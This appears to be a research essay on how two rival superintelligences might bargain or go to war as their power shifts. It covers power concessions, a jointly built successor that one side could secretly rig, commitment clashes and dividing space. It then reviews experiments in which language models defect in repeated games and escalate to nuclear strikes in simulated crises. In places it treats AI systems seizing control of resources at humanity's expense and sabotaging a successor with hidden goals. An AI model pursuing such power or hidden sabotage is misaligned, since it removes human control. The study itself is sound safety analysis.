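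One remedy is for A to hand over some of its power. Chadefaux shows in a two-period model that war never occurs if the rivals can bargain over the sources of their strength as well as the prize. Suppose the prize yields 1 unit in each period, neither side discounts, and A's chance of victory is about to rise from 40% to 90%. If B fights at once, it gets 1.2 units on average, minus the damage it suffers in the war. If it waits, it can expect at most 1 unit now and 0.1 later, minus the same damage, so it fights. But if A gives up enough weapons to keep its later chance at 80%, B can expect 1.2 units from waiting, minus the same damage, and no longer gains by fighting at once. A gives up the first period's prize but still gains overall, because the deal avoids the damage the war would do to both sides.

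States have sometimes limited or offset their growing power to reassure rivals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped ships to calm fears about its growing navy. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 placed two industries essential for war under a joint authority, which reassured France without holding back German growth as the Versailles treaty had. Joint control of chip factories could serve the same purpose for two superintelligences. In the partition of Poland in 1772, Austria received Polish territory as compensation for Russia's victories over Turkey, which had alarmed it. Two superintelligences could similarly balance their power at humanity's expense.

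Trading power is harder when the resources being divided are a source of power, as they would be in space, where energy can run factories or weapons. Chadefaux shows that even a series of small concessions, which kept the peace in Fearon's 1996 paper, can fail in this case if the rivals discount the future differently. The most dangerous combination is a patient declining side and an impatient rising one, because the rising side won't give up much now for later peace. If A's developers were likely to replace it next year, B would have good reason to worry. The two systems in this example are equally patient, so they do not have that problem.

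Chadefaux describes two other obstacles. First, giving up weapons to satisfy one rival weakens a side against everyone else, which here includes any third AI system. Second, some capabilities, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided finely enough. Knowledge is also hard to give up, since A could give B a new algorithm but could not easily prove that it had kept no copy. Letting both sides keep the algorithm would avoid that problem.

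### A successor that serves both

A more drastic solution is for A and B to build a new system together, give it a goal that combines theirs, and transfer all their power to it. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". Once the new system controlled everything, later changes in the strength of A or B would not matter, and both sides could stop spending resources on arms.

*Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay, argues that such deals could end the rivalry between rising and declining powers that Thucydides blamed for the war between Athens and Sparta. It predicts that either one side will outgrow the rest or the rivals will use AI systems to negotiate and enforce a permanent settlement. In both cases, a single system ends up with all the military power. The closest precedent it gives is the American states, which created a federal government with power over them.

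The transfer could give one side a reason to attack, because the side that hands over its hardware first is briefly weaker. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the hardware they still hold, the successor stays neutral during the transfer, and the winner of a war would take everything. If A goes first and hands over a fraction h of its hardware, B's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − h).

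If war would permanently destroy 1% of the prize, B has no reason to attack as long as h is below 2%. The two sides could then take turns handing over 2% of their remaining hardware to the successor, which after 35 rounds would control as much hardware as the two of them combined. If war would only cause a century's delay, each step would have to be smaller than 4 parts in 100 million, and the same transfer would take about 17 million rounds. At one round a second, that is 200 days, which A and B could easily wait.

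Sabotage is a more serious worry, because B may have secretly designed the successor to serve B alone. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges that examining an AI system's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, does not reveal how it will behave, and that any tool used to check it also needs checking. The paper argues that the rivals do not need perfect verification, only enough to make the deal better than the alternative.

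How sure A must be that B hasn't rigged the successor depends on the same quantities as the bargaining range. If q is the chance that B has rigged it to take everything, A values an equal deal at (1 − q) times a sure half. With values proportional to size, A prefers the deal to a war that destroys 1% only if q is below 1%. If war would cause only a century's delay, q must be below 2 in 100 million, and no method of inspection is likely to provide that much assurance. With square-root values, A can accept a risk of nearly 30%. The essay's optimism therefore seems reasonable for agents with diminishing returns, but much less so for agents whose values are proportional to size.

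### Commitments that clash

A and B could instead remain separate and bind themselves to an agreement. Clifton suggests that each could let the other inspect a copy of it to check which commitments it had really made. People cannot offer this kind of inspection, which would remove the commitment problem in Fearon's model of a single power shift.

But the same ability lets a side bind itself to unreasonable demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) sets out a general model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. In the model, each AI can commit before bargaining to a procedure that sets its demands and its response if the talks fail. The procedure can depend on what the other side has chosen. For example, an AI might commit to demanding everything from a rival that would provably give in, and otherwise accepting no less than half.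 If one side has locked in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, the talks fail and each side carries out the response it committed to, which may mean war.

The cheaper a war would be, the more tempting it is to gamble on a high demand. Suppose A can accept an equal split or commit to demanding 60%, and B will either give in or fight:

| Value of a share | Damage from war | Chance of B giving in that makes the demand worthwhile |
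|---|---|---|
| Proportional to its size | A century's delay | 1 in 10 million |
| Proportional to its size | 1% permanently destroyed | 5% |
| Its square root | 1% permanently destroyed | 76% |

If B reasons in the same way, both may commit to 60% and end up in a war that neither wanted.

A could avoid some of these clashes by learning about B's commitments before making its own, but that gives B a reason to commit first. DiGiovanni observes that A might avoid learning about B until it was ready to make a more sophisticated commitment. B would then know that committing early could not influence A. But B might do the same, and both could end up making incompatible demands. In the model, the two sides need not predict each other's commitments correctly. Superintelligences would not necessarily do so either, since each would be trying to predict an equally capable rival.

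Clifton suggests that if the two sides' first commitments clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and perhaps a third, before they fight. Another proposal is a surrogate goal, which makes an AI system respond to a threat against something whose loss would do no harm exactly as it would to a threat against what it really values. If the other side threatens that thing instead and carries out the threat, nothing of value is lost. Both ideas work only if the other side can verify them and both sides adopt them before making any rigid demands.

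### Borders protected by distance

A defensive advantage in space might enforce an agreement. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises the possibility that a settled star system would be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever first received it could keep it indefinitely. In that case, if A and B divided the galaxies equally, becoming stronger later would not help A take B's half.

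Over the largest distances, this protection is close to absolute. Suppose A takes all the galaxies in one half of the sky and B takes the rest. Two galaxies 10 billion light years from Earth in opposite directions are 20 billion light years apart. This is beyond the 16.5-billion-light-year limit, so nothing that leaves one from now on can ever reach the other. Neighbouring galaxies along the border would remain in contact for much longer, sometimes for more than 100 billion years, so it would make sense to keep the border short.

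Distance also makes it impossible to police the agreement from Earth. Ord calculates that a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light can return or send a message home only from within half the maximum distance it could reach. Seven eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance. Before launching distant colonies, A and B would have to settle how those colonies would behave, because neither could correct them afterwards.

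The division becomes hard to reverse only once the ships are well on their way. Suppose both sides launched ships on the same day at 98% of the speed of light, and A defeated B on Earth a century later. A could not catch B's ships with ships of the same speed. But if A had learned by then to build ships that travel at 99% of the speed of light, they would overtake B's after about 9,700 light years, still within the Milky Way. A rise in power can therefore undo even this kind of agreement, unless the ships already travel close to the fastest speed physics allows.

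### The danger of the first few years

All of these arrangements take time to set up, and the balance of power might change first. *How to make the future better* warns that whoever first seized the unclaimed resources of the solar system could gain a billion times the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. This could make a small technological lead permanent without a fight. If B saw that A was about to seize these resources, B would have to act before A's factories were running.

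A and B could compromise by banning the settlement of space for a thousand years. The delay would reduce the total resources they could reach by only 2 parts in 10 million, and would give them plenty of time to inspect each other and design a successor. But a side that broke the ban successfully might gain the other's entire half, so the ban would need reliable enforcement from the start, when the two sides would have had the least time to develop it.

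Clifton identifies two reasons why early systems might fail at this. They may be able to start a destructive war well before they can inspect a rival's mind or design a trustworthy successor, in which case the first AGIs would be little better than people at making deals. And even systems that could make themselves more transparent might choose not to, because a rival could get ahead while they did the work. Partial progress could also make matters worse, because if threats became more credible before agreements did, an AI system might make more threats and have to carry out more of them.

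Some information might stay hidden however capable the two sides became. If B's willingness to fight depended on the workings of an entire civilisation, A might have to run an enormous simulation to discover it, and still could not be sure that B had supplied accurate data. B might also have a weakness that it could not safely reveal. Clifton's answer to this second problem is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its secrets only if A is bound not to use them against it. In theory, this always makes an efficient agreement possible if the necessary commitments and disclosures are feasible, but both may be infeasible in the first few years.

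*Freeing Thucydides* concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse and that one side may gain a decisive advantage before anyone can complete a deal. Its author hopes that, as such an advantage approaches, the others would be pushed to negotiate while they still had something to bargain with. A reader replied that rising stakes could instead lead someone to attack, because the prospect of losing everything would become intolerable.

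A declining agent may negotiate or fight early, and its values do not determine which is more likely. An agent with strongly diminishing returns gains the most from a guaranteed share, so it should be the most eager to negotiate. But without a guarantee, it has the same motive to fight early as any other declining side. Its willingness to compromise prevents a war only if the two sides can make an agreement binding before the balance of power shifts.

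## How current language models respond to a longer future

Researchers can already test whether language models act differently when a game is likely to last longer, although no existing AI agent is known to discount the future at one part in a trillion. Some of these tests repeat classic experiments on cooperation, and others simulate wars. Separate studies measure how language models choose between sooner and later rewards.

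### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. The main tournaments each began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, and two copies each of a model from OpenAI and one from Google. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and then the most successful strategies gained copies at the expense of the weakest. Before every move, the model's prompt included the payoffs, the match history, the chance that the match would end after that round, and an instruction to maximise its total score.

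The game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, which corresponds to a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5.

| Continuation probability | Average length of a match | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 10 rounds | 87.6% | 85.2% |
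| 0.75 | 4 rounds | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.3 rounds | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. OpenAI's model cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and it died out before the third phase of that tournament. Two older models showed a similar contrast. When the continuation probability fell from 0.9 to 0.75, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate dropped from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

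In one written explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway to build trust, so it had not simply overlooked the horizon. Gemini's explanations mentioned the length of the game more often. At a continuation probability of 0.75, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of sampled moves when its explanation mentioned the length and 81.6% when it didn't. Thinking about the horizon may have led Gemini to defect, or it may have mentioned the horizon mainly when it was about to defect anyway.

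Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and cooperation also depends on the opponents. In the shortest matches, Gemini was soon playing mostly against copies of itself, so its many defections are not independent evidence. When the chance of another round was 0.75, both newer models cooperated about twice as often as Dal Bó's students, but they faced many strategies that reward cooperation.

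### When an attack ends the game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a harsher game. In each period, two copies of a model choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for each copy are attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

Every game had a limit of ten periods, but the baseline prompt described the number only as unknown. War broke out in 65% of the baseline games and in 100% of the games where the prompt gave the number as exactly ten. Claude Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 100%. Since the limit was the same in both versions, the difference came from the information in the prompt. In the second version, many of the models' explanations worked backwards from the last period, as in the standard argument against cooperating when the end is known.

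This is good evidence that a known end matters to these models, but weaker evidence about their patience, because Chupilkin did not compare long games with short ones and an unknown end could be one period away. Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 started in the first period. GPT-5 often argued that attacking at once guaranteed avoiding the worst outcome, without considering the value of later periods. Across all versions, including one with three players and one with public messages, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's.

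An attacker in Chupilkin's game gains once and then the game ends, so a longer future can only make restraint more attractive. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment with students, by contrast, the winner kept the whole prize in every later round, and a longer future led to more fighting.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

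GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games, the level for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In deadline games it was 900, which is higher than the level for threatening to destroy cities. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in all deadline games. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game.

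A deadline can end a model's restraint. In one 20-turn crisis game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into all-out war. A reputation for restraint is worth little when few turns remain, and a side that is about to lose everything has no future gains to protect by holding back.

But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one, each side was told that hesitating meant annihilation, and in another that defeat would destroy its government. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and changes in world power. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Besides shortening the future, a deadline that awards victory to whoever is ahead creates a moment when the loser loses everything. The sample is also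 small, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English and that another language might encourage more restraint.

The open-ended games were not peaceful either. Eight of the nine ended in a decisive victory before the 40-turn limit, and GPT-5.2's restraint mostly let its rivals advance. No model made even a symbolic concession in any of the 21 games.

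### Choices between sooner and later rewards

To measure patience more directly, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave language models a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers yield a daily discount rate k, which gives a payoff t days away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). The formula for an agent unsure of its risk of ending has the same shape. The last column below uses each k to extrapolate the weight of a payoff one year away, which is longer than any delay in the questions.

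| Model and method | k per day | Weight on a payoff a year away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, standard questions | 0.0016 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard questions | 0.0025 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, playing a heroin user | 0.0041 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, later sum adjusted until the answer changes (median) | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| Human control group, standard questions | 0.013 | 0.17 |

Even a weight of 0.63 implies a discount rate of 58% over the first year, far above the rates that make tiny shifts in power dangerous. Qwen3-4B went from more patient than the human group to less patient when the researchers changed only the method of measurement. In the role of a heroin user, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, and its output described the wait as practice in impulse control.

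In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how far instructions can change a model's patience. They asked 12 models to choose between small sums at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and estimated each model's discount factor on a scale from 0.62 to 0.95. Two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, covered most of that range when prompts told them to be present-oriented or future-oriented. Both also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. Most of the others hardly responded, and GPT-4o discounted more heavily when told to think of the future. Because the scale stops at 0.95, it could not have identified an agent with a discount factor near 1.

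*AI Financial Advice* (2026) fitted an economic model of lifetime saving to the advice that language models give, and found an implied yearly discount factor (δ) of 1.034. Taken literally, this means a benefit a century away counts 28 times as much as the same benefit today. The advice relies on simple rules for saving and withdrawing money, which probably explains the figure better than extreme patience does. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and also found several values of δ above 1. However, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, cites earlier work in which language models discounted more steeply than humans. The estimates differ so much that they may reflect the format of the questions as much as any stable preference.

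### Testing a shift in power

No published experiment appears to have put language models in a bargaining game in which power shifts. Chupilkin mentions shifting power only as a possible extension. Two of Payne's scenarios come closest. They describe one side as rising and the other as declining, but relative strength changes only through combat. Payne found references to a closing window of opportunity in all of these games, but by Claude's own account, the scenario described the opportunity as one that might not come again.

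Tingley's experiment would be easy to adapt. A language model could play B, the declining side, with 1 point to divide each round and the same costs and odds as in the original. A simple program could play A and always offer B 0.9 points in the first round, then only as much as B could get by fighting. This would rule out the low offers that made Tingley's results harder to interpret. In half the games, as a control, A's chance of victory would stay at 30% instead of rising to 70%. Fearon's model gives the smallest first-round offer that B should accept:

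| A's chance of victory | Continuation probability 0.3 | Continuation probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Rises to 70% | 0.73 | 1.57 |

B should therefore reject 0.9 only when A's chance rises and the game is likely to continue. A model that was just aggressive would reject it in all four cases, while one that had only learned to cooperate in long games would accept it in all four.

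The experimenter could also try a continuation probability of 0.99. Games would then last 100 rounds on average, which is too long for most sessions with students. Fighting immediately would be worth 69.8 points to B, while accepting A's offer of the entire first-round point would be worth only 30.5. If a model still accepted, a small arithmetic error would be very unlikely to explain its choice.

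The wording and the order of the options would need to vary each time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments and found that moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it. Describing the game in unfamiliar terms would also help, since a model may have been trained on Fearon's work.

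### A stated horizon and a model's own patience

In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, the experimenters supplied the discount factor by stating the chance of another round and telling the models to maximise their score. Gemini's defection in short matches showed that it could apply a given horizon, but not how much weight it would give the future without one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has the same limitation. Its prompts assign different levels of patience to buyers and sellers bargaining over supply contracts, and the paper cautions that the results reflect those prompts, not any intrinsic bias in the models.

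Rios-Sialer and colleagues found some evidence of this difference inside Qwen3-4B. They copied internal activity from one run of the model into another to see which parts affected its choice. Many components mattered when the prompts stated a time limit, but without one the choice depended mainly on a few attention layers, which carry information from one part of the text to another. The result without a time limit comes from only ten pairs of prompts and one small model.

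Leaving the horizon out of the prompt is not enough to reveal a model's own patience. A model that chooses $85 in two months over a smaller sum today never receives the money and does not have to wait. Its answer may only reflect descriptions of sensible people in its training data. A better test would give an agent a budget to spend or invest over several weeks, without telling it how far ahead to look. If the agent discounted at the same rate across different tasks and wordings, it would be more reasonable to call that rate its own.

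### Why a long-lived agent might act differently

The theory of patient rivals assumes that an agent has stable goals and weighs all its possible gains and losses over time. The models in these experiments did not reliably do either. They also had nothing lasting at stake, since each match ended within a few dozen turns and the winner gained no resources it could use elsewhere.

An agent with stable long-term goals might follow the theory more closely, including where it predicts war. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in nearly one-off games is therefore weak evidence that such an agent would cooperate, because the agent might not share the model's tendency to cooperate at its own expense. GPT-5.2's escalation under a deadline is equally weak evidence that long-lived agents would be aggressive, because they might never face a deadline.

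Training can also change the relevant preferences. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an openly available model to target levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched those targets. If developers can set time preference the same way, an agent's patience will depend on what they choose, or on what training for long tasks happens to produce.
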